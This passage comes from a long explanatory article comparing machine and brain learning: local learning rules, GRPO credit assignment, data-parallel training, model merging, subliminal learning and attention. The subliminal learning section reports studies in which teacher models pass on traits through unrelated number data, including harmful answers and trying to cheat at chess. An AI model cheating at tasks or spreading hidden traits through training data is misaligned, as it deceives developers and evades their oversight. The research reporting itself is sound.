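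Finally, most neurons communicate in spikes, which are all-or-nothing pulses. A small change in input doesn't affect whether a neuron fires unless it moves the input across the firing threshold, so the slope in the layer rule is zero away from the threshold and undefined at it. Engineers get around this by keeping the spikes in the forward pass but calculating the backward pass as if the response were smooth. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a spiking network trained this way that correctly labelled 85.65% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. But the method still uses backpropagation, so it addresses only the objection about spikes.

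A more biological approach, called e-prop, gives each synapse a temporary trace of recent activity in the neurons it connects. A later signal from the output turns this trace into a weight change, so the network doesn't have to replay its activity in reverse. Networks trained with e-prop have learned to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, though not as well as those trained with backpropagation.

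### How well the alternatives scale

Al Mubasher and Awad collected the largest tests of these methods. The table also includes Forward-Forward learning, in which each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, without receiving errors from the layers above. Product feedback alignment is a variant that sends errors back through a product of weight matrices.

| Method | Large test | Result |
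|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet, 50-layer network | 76.6% correct, against 77.1% for backpropagation |
| Kolen–Pollack | ImageNet, 50-layer network | 76.1%, against 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet, 18-layer network | 69.3% in its better version, against 69.7% |
| Feedback alignment | ImageNet | About a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy |
| Forward-Forward | ImageNet | 26.2%, against 76.2% for a standard network |
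| Predictive coding | Reduced version of ImageNet, about 15 layers | Approaches backpropagation |
| Dendritic Localized Learning | Small images and small parts of ImageNet | Competitive with backpropagation |

The best-performing methods come close to backpropagation in performance, but they are also the most similar to it, because they send errors back through weights that approximate the forward ones. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, no strictly local rule has matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet task or in a GPT-type language model. So weight transport now looks like a much weaker objection than non-locality.

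Adding biological constraints tends to make learning harder, though the effect depends on the task. Most neurons either excite or inhibit the neurons they connect to, whereas an artificial unit can do both. In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) built a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units and sent output errors directly to its hidden layers. It recognised 96.7% of handwritten digits, 0.9 percentage points below a version of feedback alignment without this constraint. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where it scored 61.7% against 69.1%. But the method matched or beat backpropagation on two of three simulated movement tasks.

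None of this rules out local learning in the brain. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that graphics chips are particularly well suited to backpropagation's large, regular blocks of multiplication and handle sparse local updates less efficiently. Brains have very different hardware and don't learn from a million labelled photographs. Poor results on ImageNet therefore show that a local rule isn't yet a good replacement for backpropagation, but they are much weaker evidence about whether neurons use that rule.

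### Does the brain approximate gradients?

Some neuroscientists think the brain roughly follows the gradient without running backpropagation as a computer does. This is plausible because learning only needs weight changes that reduce the error overall, as feedback alignment shows. Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that dendrites and the circuits around them could carry suitable error signals in real time. If so, recordings should show neurons getting different teaching signals depending on how each one affects the result.

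In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals in mice. The final version appeared in *Nature* on 25 February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Researchers usually cannot know how one neuron contributes to a task, so the team designed a task in which they chose how neurons contributed.

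In an experiment on six mice, researchers picked two intermingled groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex. The difference in activity between the groups rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. More activity in one group moved the pattern towards the target, and more in the other moved it away.

The researchers recorded signals near each neuron's cell body and farther out along its dendrite, where feedback is thought to arrive. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers measured whether the dendrite's signal was larger or smaller than the cell body's activity predicted. As the pattern moved towards the target, the dendritic signal was relatively strong in the helpful neurons and weak in the harmful ones, and this reversed as the pattern moved away. All six mice showed this effect. A single signal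 broadcast to every neuron would have affected both groups the same way.

When the researchers activated inhibitory neurons that suppress the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice learned less well. This is the strongest evidence so far that neurons in the cortex get their own teaching signals. However, the signals followed whether the error was rising or falling, whereas in standard backpropagation they would follow its size. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only help control activity from moment to moment.

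The case for backpropagation has a further gap. The apparatus read the chosen neurons directly, so they acted as output units. In our chain, the experiment tests for something like the error of −1 at the output, not the −2 that training finds by going back through the second weight. Nearby neurons whose activity correlated with the chosen groups showed similar signals, but they may simply share inputs with those groups.

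Better evidence would come from neurons one or more steps before those that control the result. Their teaching signals should reverse if the connections ahead of them change from helpful to harmful, and these signals should predict later changes in the strength of the neurons' synapses. No one has found this yet, so backpropagation has no known human counterpart. Evidence from mice now supports neuron-specific error signals, a coarser description of the same mechanism.

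### Learning when only the final answer gets a score

Backpropagation needs an error to work back from. When a model solves a maths problem over several hundred tokens, a program may be able to score only the final answer. Reinforcement learning uses that one score to adjust the probabilities of all the tokens that led to the answer.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares several answers to the same question:

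1. The model produces, say, eight answers. Two are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0.
2. The mean score is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
3. The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Dividing by it gives about 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. These numbers are called advantages.
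4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Backpropagation finds the weight changes that would make each token more likely, and training multiplies those changes by the advantage. A negative advantage therefore makes a token less likely.

A correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about 2.65, and each wrong answer would have an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight were correct or all were wrong, the model would learn nothing from the scores, because no answer would be better than the rest.

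GRPO gives every step of an answer the same credit, although backpropagation divides credit precisely among the weights. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, identifies this lack of step-level credit as the limitation that most newer methods try to fix.

Suppose a model works out 36 + 59 by writing that 6 + 9 is 15 and 3 + 5 is 8, then answers 85. The only mistake is the missing carry, but GRPO makes every step less likely, including the two correct additions. The method can still work because the same additions also appear in correct answers, where GRPO makes them more likely. Over enough samples, these increases should offset much of the undeserved decrease.

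### Dopamine and reflection

The human process closest to this kind of learning probably involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence many others. Etter describes the proposal that dopamine signals temporal-difference errors, which are changes in how much reward the brain expects. The error is positive when a reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Francioni and colleagues cite evidence from rodents and people that dopamine contributes to learning in tasks where brain activity controls a display.

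GRPO also compares a result with an expectation, but it assigns credit differently. Suppose a student thinks she has a 25% chance of solving a problem. Halfway through, a useful idea raises her estimate to 80%, and she then gets the answer right. If a correct answer scores 1, her prediction errors are 0.55 when she has the idea and 0.20 when she succeeds. These add up to 0.75, which equals a correct answer's score minus the mean in the GRPO example. The temporal-difference method gives most of the credit to the idea, while GRPO gives the full 0.75 to every token, including those written before the idea.

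Backpropagation divides credit among connections more precisely than learning through chemicals like dopamine does. Mark Harnett, who led the mouse study, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that such chemical learning is inefficient because all the neurons and synapses get essentially the same signal. The brain can target the signal somewhat if only recently active synapses respond to it. GRPO also starts with one number, but backpropagation uses it to compute a separate change for each weight.

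Dopamine's timing advantage may also be smaller in practice than in theory. Von Hünerbein and colleagues describe chemical signals like dopamine as slow and imprecise, and Etter doubts that they are the main way the brain assigns credit. These signals might work alongside more specific ones in dendrites.

GRPO's group of answers has no obvious counterpart in one person. The model generates all eight answers from the same weights and the same question, and none affects the others. A person who tries a problem eight times remembers the earlier attempts. Eight students working separately are a closer match, but each begins with different knowledge.

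People can also look back and work out which step went wrong. A student who got 85 for 36 + 59 might notice the missing carry and practise only carrying. People may blame the wrong step or not know how they reached an answer, but when this reflection works, they can learn from one mistake without changing how they do the other steps. A language model can sometimes find a mistake in its own working too, but plain GRPO gives the mistake and its correction the same advantage.

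### Giving credit to single steps

An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gives different tokens different amounts of credit. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from the text so far. If the prediction rises after a token, that token gets more credit. PPO is closer than GRPO to the temporal-difference account of dopamine, but errors in the critic's predictions lead to errors in the credit.

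GRPO dropped the critic, and researchers have since looked for other ways to tell good steps from bad ones. One is to train a process reward model, which scores each step of an attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats these models as a form of credit assignment because they break a final result into contributions from separate steps.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that don't need people to label individual steps. PRIME trains a second language model using only final results, then scores each token by how much more likely this model makes it than a fixed reference model does. GRPO-VPS measures, at several points in the model's working, how likely the model is to give the correct answer. If that probability rises from 30% to 60% after one part of the working and drops to 10% after the next, the first part helped and the second hurt.

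The problem is more serious for agents, which act through many rounds of commands and results. One wrong command may ruin a long, otherwise correct attempt. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes methods that compare attempts at points where they reached the same state. Its own method, for agents that type commands into a computer, uses the structure of the commands to divide the credit.

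*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, finds that most training methods for language models still learn from the result of the whole attempt, because usually only that result is scored. Giving every step equal credit is therefore common in current training methods but not inherent to machine learning, and it could become less common as developers find easier ways to score individual steps.

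## Pooling, merging and passing on what models learn

Backpropagation turns a batch of examples into a list of numbers, one for each weight. Any machine with the same weights can use that list, even if it never processed the examples. Developers rely on this to train nearly all large models.

### Data-parallel training

In data-parallel training, a developer puts identical copies of a network on many machines and gives each copy different data. Each step goes like this:

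1. Every copy processes its own batch of examples and computes a gradient.
2. The machines exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Every copy makes the same change to its weights, so all the copies are identical again.

With K copies, the update is:

w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here w is the list of weights, η is the step size and g₁ to g_K are the gradients from the copies. Each gradient is an average over that copy's batch. If every batch has B examples, the average of the K gradients equals the average gradient over all K × B examples. A single machine that processed all those examples as one batch would therefore make the same update.

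Suppose a network has one weight, currently 1, and multiplies its input by that weight. The error is again half the squared difference between output and target. Copy A gets the input 1 with the target 2, so its gradient is (1 − 2) × 1 = −1. Copy B gets the input 2 with the target 5, so its gradient is (2 − 5) × 2 = −6. The average is −3.5, and a step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 1.35 in both copies. Copy A never processed B's example, but on that example it would now output 2.7 instead of 2, closer to the target of 5.

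In practice the match is not quite exact, because of rounding and because some networks have layers whose output depends on which examples share a batch. The match also requires the copies to synchronise after every step. If A and B each take two steps alone and then average their weights, they get 1.575, whereas two steps on the combined batch give 1.6125.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets copies of a model train separately for hundreds of steps before they share their weight changes. In a test with eight groups of machines, it trained language models about as well as synchronising the copies at every step did, with 500 times less communication.

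Data-parallel training gives the same result as one learner training with a larger batch, so it is not a new way of learning from data. It has no human counterpart because a person cannot learn in a thousand places at once, as a single model can.

### Hinton's argument about sharing knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. The same digital model can run on different hardware, so thousands of copies can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

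A brain's knowledge depends on its particular wiring and dies with it. Hinton says the same would be true of very low-power analogue computers that exploit the quirks of their circuits. A learner can acquire such knowledge only by imitating a teacher's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

In talks, Hinton has estimated that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a model with a trillion weights can share about a trillion bits at a time. Both estimates are very rough and don't measure quite the same thing. Much of a gradient is noise or repetition. In 2017, Yujun Lin and colleagues cut the gradient data that machines exchange by 270 to 600 times without losing accuracy, mainly by sending only the largest changes and saving up the rest. A sentence can also have a larger effect than its 100 bits suggest, because the listener interprets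 it using what they already know. Still, a trillion divided by 600 is more than a billion, so Hinton's conclusion would hold even if his estimates were far off.

A stronger limitation is that averaged gradients help only if the copies have the same architecture and almost the same weights. For example, reversing the signs of both weights in the two-weight chain from the previous section leaves its output and error unchanged but reverses both gradients. Averaging the gradients of the original and reversed chains therefore gives zero, and neither chain learns anything.

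Brains differ from one another much more than these two chains do. Even if a neuroscientist could record every change in one person's synapses during a piano lesson, no one else would have a matching set of synapses to apply those changes to.

People pool knowledge through teaching and culture. A teacher provides words and demonstrations, and the pupil's brain has to find its own way to produce similar results. In distillation, developers similarly train a student model on a teacher model's outputs. But developers can also average models' weight changes, which has no counterpart in people.

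Culture makes up for some of the slowness of teaching. Millions of people can read the same book, and their brains don't need to match the author's. Hinton compares a model trained on pooled data with one person, but a university or a scientific field would be a fairer comparison for breadth of knowledge. Language models also got much of their breadth from text that people produced through this slower way of sharing knowledge.

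The procedure differs even from how groups of people pool what they learn. Scientists mostly share conclusions they have put into words, whereas copies of a network pool weight changes that nobody has described. The copies can therefore share skills that people find hard to explain, such as recognising a face.

### Merging models

Developers can also combine models after training them separately. The simplest way is to average each weight across the models. Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead adds or subtracts the weight changes from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

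The table shows three weights of an imaginary model that two developers have fine-tuned, one on French and the other on algebra.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| French model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Algebra model | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Change from French | +0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Change from algebra | 0 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Original plus both changes | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
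| Average of the two models | 1.2 | 1.75 | 3.05 |
| Original minus the French change | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Adding both changes to the original model is meant to produce one model that is good at French and algebra. Averaging the two fine-tuned models adds half of each change instead. Subtracting the French change is meant to make the original model worse at French, and the same method is more useful for removing unwanted skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

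Merging can fail because a network's output is not simply the sum of the effects of its weights. It tends to work when the changes are small and affect different weights. In the table, French training lowers the third weight and algebra training raises it, so adding the changes gives a weight that suits neither task. A 2023 method called TIES-Merging reduces such conflicts by discarding small changes and then, for each weight, keeping only the changes in the direction with the larger total.

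A shared starting point matters here too. Averaging the weights of the two chains above gives 0 and 0, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. Two larger networks may also have the units that do a particular job in different places. In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. When the two networks had started from different random weights, the average was much worse than either. When they had started from the same random weights, the average was better than either, even though the two had trained on different data. Researchers have since found ways to rearrange one network's units to match another's before averaging, but these have worked best for very wide networks.

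Merging seems to become easier as models grow. In 2024, Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight specialised models of 1 billion to 64 billion parameters each. Larger models merged better, and so did models specialised from a base model already trained to follow instructions. The AI company Cohere reported in 2025 that it had built its Command A model partly by training separate expert models in areas such as code and mathematics, then merging them.

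People can average their answers, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. Similarly, an ensemble averages the outputs of several models, which don't need to share a starting point. But people have no way to average whatever produced the guesses in each person's head.

### Subliminal learning

A shared starting point can also let one model pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in April 2026. Their best-known experiment works as follows:

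1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student is another copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

A GPT-4.1 student trained on numbers written by a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the preference. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a teacher that tended to give harmful answers began to give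 harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Two findings make it unlikely that the numbers contain an ordinary clue that the filter missed. First, shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes. If certain numbers stood for owls, their order would not matter. Second, the effect largely disappears when the student comes from a different base model. A Qwen model, for example, did not pick up the preference from GPT-4.1's numbers, although it should have been able to learn an ordinary clue.

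Some transfer can occur between different base models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a Llama model on a million number lists from a Qwen model they had told to love cats. Llama then named cats as its favourite in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

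Favourite animals are a simple trait, and an instruction is enough to produce one. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, a study whose authors include three from the original team, tested more complex ones:

| What the teacher did | Training data for the student | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% for a student of the original model |
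| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | Number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% if the name was male |
| Tried to cheat at chess | Number lists | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

In the letter-counting test, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8% when the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers in both teacher and student. But a student built on a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. This student was able to learn the skill, since training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

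Dubiński and colleagues strengthened some of these effects by giving students more information than number lists contain. In the chess test and the main French test, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each step. A student could also learn the French rule from ordinary number lists, but that took 4.5 million lists instead of about 90,000, and the student then answered in French at most 17% of the time.

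Students don't copy a teacher's traits exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a teacher that preferred emerald sometimes increased the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 tests with various traits, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait.

Students may also pick up a teacher's topic without its attitude to that topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that expressed love for cats and others on numbers from a teacher that expressed hatred of them. When asked what animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite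 65% of the time if the teacher expressed love for it but only 3% if the teacher expressed hatred of it.

### Why a shared starting point lets traits pass

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain subliminal learning. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step, then one small step by the student towards imitating the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher overall, whatever inputs the student is trained on.

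The proof is short. Call the teacher's change in weights d. Let J be the table of rates at which the model's outputs change with each weight, on the inputs that the student sees. After a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student reduces the squared difference with a step of size α, its own change in weights is:

s = α Jᵀ(Jd)

Multiplying two changes weight by weight and adding up the results measures how far they point the same way. For s and d, the sum is α times the squared length of Jd, which can't be negative.

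Suppose the teacher's training changes two weights by +0.2 and −0.1. On some unrelated input, the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either weight, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. With α = 0.5, the student raises both weights by 0.05. Only the first change is in the same direction as the teacher's, but the overlap between the two steps is still positive: 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Because the teacher's step reduced its error on its own task, the student's step also reduces the student's error on that task, at least slightly, even though the student was never trained on it.

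If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training. Training the student then mostly removes those differences, so the argument no longer holds.

The theorem has strict assumptions and doesn't establish how large the effect will be. The overlap can be zero if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the chosen inputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result because it doesn't guarantee that the student will keep moving in the right direction over many steps, or once the teacher has moved far from its starting point.

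Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on the ten digit outputs, then trained students from the teacher's starting weights to match only its three extra outputs on images of random noise. The students saw no digits during training but recognised 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

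The student's gradient was almost at right angles to the gradient for recognising digits, but it had a slight positive overlap on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that overlap from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that many tiny overlaps caused the learning in this network.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains two more features of this experiment. A small number of extra outputs limits how much of the teacher's change the student can detect. Random noise works better than real images because it activates the network's units more broadly and so reveals more of that change.

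The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because an instruction changes the teacher's activations but not its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers found that instructions such as "You love cats" act much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing them, the student acquired almost none of the trait. On this account, transfer fails between different base models because they represent cats with different patterns of activation.

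A single vector probably isn't the whole explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random network, and its student partly acquired this skill through unrelated text. The best steering vector they found matched the student on whole-number inputs like those used to train the teacher. When they added 0.5 to every input, the student's predictions still explained 29% of the variation in the correct outputs, while those made with the vector explained only 11%.

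### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to each table of weights. The addition is the product of two narrow tables, whose width is called the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, full fine-tuning can adjust a million numbers independently, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts only 2,000.

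Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B on sets of 10,000 number lists and varied the LoRA rank. A preference for cats passed most strongly to Qwen at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same default Qwen prompt as in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the model mentioned them in 8.9%. Much of the effect came from how the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

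Feng and colleagues replied to the claim about rank by tuning the learning rate, or step size, separately for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. After this tuning, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and weakened steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists, a student at rank 1 named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

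However, with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists many times didn't have the same effect, perhaps because a student can memorise a small set without learning what made the teacher different. Penalising large weight changes also helped, raising the share of answers naming cats from 0% to 78% in one run at rank 128 with 10,000 lists. Any method that limits how freely the student can fit the data seems to strengthen the effect, so LoRA isn't essential.

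This reply refutes the claim that subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA, but it doesn't show that the effect is robust. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the strongest preferences. When they instead chose the rates at which students best predicted new number lists, as a developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to students at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs barely did at any rank. They also tested students with the same default system prompt as in training, so they didn't answer the objection about prompts.

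Neither study can establish how the original GPT-4.1 result arose, because Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned that model through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

### Comparison with unconscious imitation

Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the subliminal learning study for *Nature*, suggested a human comparison in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. In his example, a professor of underwater basket weaving talks only about baskets in class but drinks and gambles at home, and some of the students become addicted to alcohol and gambling. His point was that this would be very surprising in people.

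People pick up behaviour without noticing. In a 1999 study by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh, people who worked alongside a stranger tended to rub their faces or shake their feet more if the stranger did the same. But they could see the behaviour they copied, whereas the owl student's training data contains nothing about owls.

Unconscious pattern learning is a closer human parallel. Arthur Reber showed in 1967 that people who memorise strings of letters built by hidden rules can later recognise new strings that follow the same rules, often without being able to state them. A student model also picks up statistical patterns in the teacher's numbers that people don't notice. But the student can acquire the teacher's preference for an animal from those numbers, while there was no sign that Reber's participants acquired any of the experimenter's preferences from the letter strings.

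For subliminal learning to occur in people, loving owls would have to change which numbers someone writes down, and practising those numbers would have to make another person fonder of owls. The first is possible, since people are bad at choosing numbers at random and their habits might vary with their interests. The second would require both people's brains to link owls to the same numbers. People do share some links through culture, such as the one between 13 and bad luck, but these are ordinary meanings that a filter can remove.

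Researchers could test this by having owl enthusiasts and a control group write lists of numbers, training other people to predict one group's lists or the other's, and then asking those people to name their favourite animals. Psychologists have not established any such effect. The weak transfer between Qwen and Llama gives little reason to expect one, because no two people start out as alike as two copies of a model do.

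## Exact access to the context and fixed long-term memory

The learning described so far changes a model's weights. A trained model can also learn from its context while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt shows how an invented code changes three words, the model can often apply the code to a fourth.

### Attention as retrieval

Transformers get information from earlier tokens through attention, which works like a lookup. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares it to using a book's index, where the entries help a reader find the page that holds the content. For each token, an attention head computes a key, a value and a query, each of which is a list of numbers. The key is like an index entry, the value is like the page, and the query represents the information to look up for the current token.

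The head compares the current query, q, with every key and turns each match into a weight:

w_s = exp(q · k_s / √D) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √D)

output = Σ_s w_s v_s

Here k_s and v_s are the key and value of token s, and D is the length of the query. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The exponential step, called softmax, makes all the weights positive and has them add up to 1.

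Suppose there are two earlier tokens and each list has four entries. (A real head also includes the current token, which this example leaves out.)

1. The query is (2, 2, 1, 0) and the first key is (3, 2, 0, 1). Their product is 6 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 10. Dividing by √4 gives a score of 5.
2. The second key is (1, −1, 0, 3). The product is 2 − 2 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the score is 0.
3. The exponential of 5 is about 148.4 and the exponential of 0 is 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about .993 and .007.
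4. If the tokens' values are 10 and 2, the output is about 9.95.

The head has almost copied the first token's value. Other heads in the same layer run their own lookups at the same time.

From one token to the next, the software keeps all the keys and values, which *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the model's key-value memory. A key from 50,000 tokens ago is exactly what it was when the model computed it, and nothing in the formula above lowers its weight because of its age.

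### What weakens retrieval

A model can have trouble finding the relevant token in its context even though the context doesn't fade. Attention weights must add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens take some of the weight. If one token scores 5 and a single other token scores 0, the first gets a weight of .993. If 1,000 other tokens score 0, its weight falls to about .13, and it would need a score of about 11.9 to get back to .993. Training can teach attention heads to produce larger scores, but the score needed rises as the context gets longer.

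Many models also treat distant tokens differently. The formula ignores word order, so developers add information about position, and some methods of doing this favour recent tokens. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a score of 5 would drop to 0 at 500 tokens away.

Other designs lose information. Sliding-window attention drops tokens beyond a certain distance, and some variants compress many tokens into fewer entries. Gershman and colleagues describe a version of attention without softmax that adds every key-value pair into one table of fixed size. This saves a lot of memory but mixes together pairs with similar keys.

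Context windows, the amounts of text that models accept, have grown from about 4,000 tokens to more than a million, according to *The First Drop of Ink* (2026). In the usual test, a model must find one fact, the "needle", in a long text. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarises two harder versions. In RULER, which includes tasks with several needles, only half of 17 models maintained satisfactory quality at 32,000 tokens, although their developers claimed that all of them could handle that much. In NoLiMa, the question and the needle share no words, so the model has to connect them by meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

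Those models are old now, and by December 2025 frontier models could reliably find needles in more than a million tokens, according to *Recursive Language Models* (2025). But they struggled with much shorter texts on OOLONG, a test in which the answer depends on almost every line. This fits how attention works, because finding a needle takes one strong match, while OOLONG requires retrieving and combining many things. Performance also depends on the material. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models' performance on Java code stayed fairly stable between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but was fragile on COBOL, an older programming language.

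Interference can greatly reduce accuracy even when the text does not get longer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing entries, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock", and asked for the latest entry in each of 46 categories. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Most wrong answers were earlier entries from the right category, even though the latest entry was still in the context.

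The attention formula suggests that this happens because the cue "visual art" matches the old entries as well as the new one. If 100 entries get the same score, the latest receives 1% of the weight, so the model needs some other way to pick it out. *Instruction Capacity* reports that, when the length of the text stayed the same, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories but right less than 5% of the time with 46. Larger models resisted interference better, but Wang and Sun found no significant benefit from a longer context window.

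### Comparison with human working memory

Old information also interferes with people's memory, but Wang and Sun cite experiments in which recall stopped getting worse after a certain point. The proposed reason is that people can detach an outdated item from its cue before storing a new one. Models seem to lack this step. Telling them to forget the earlier entries, or marking those entries as outdated, barely helped.

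*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews the evidence that transformers suffer less from interference within a sentence than people do. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they take the wrong noun as the subject. Transformers make far fewer of these errors. People also struggle to follow "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and models' word probabilities don't reflect how much readers slow down at "ate".

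Oh and Linzen suggest that transformers avoid these problems because they can perform many retrievals in parallel. Transformers may also track several readings of a sentence at once, which would explain why models predict only mild difficulty with "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. In 2023, William Timkey and Tal Linzen found that a language model with more limited memory retrieval reproduced some of the interference people experience.

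A difference in cues may explain the two sets of results. In the sentence about the keys, grammar distinguishes the right noun from the wrong one, whereas in Wang and Sun's test, the old and new entries have the same cue and differ only in order.

When a passage appears for the second time in its context, a well-trained transformer can give the words probabilities close to 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and they speed up less when rereading than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

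A fairer comparison might be a person with the book open, who can turn back and find the exact words. Turning back takes seconds and interrupts the reading, whereas every head in a standard transformer compares its query with every stored key for each new token.

These differences matter to psychologists who use language models to study reading. They calculate a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, because readers tend to spend longer on less predictable words. Models that were better at predicting text used to be better at predicting reading times too. From around 2022, studies found that more powerful models predicted reading times less well, because words are more predictable to those models than to readers. Oh and Linzen attribute this to both the models' memory of the text at hand and their knowledge from training, but call the evidence for this observational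 and preliminary.

### Adding forgetting to a transformer

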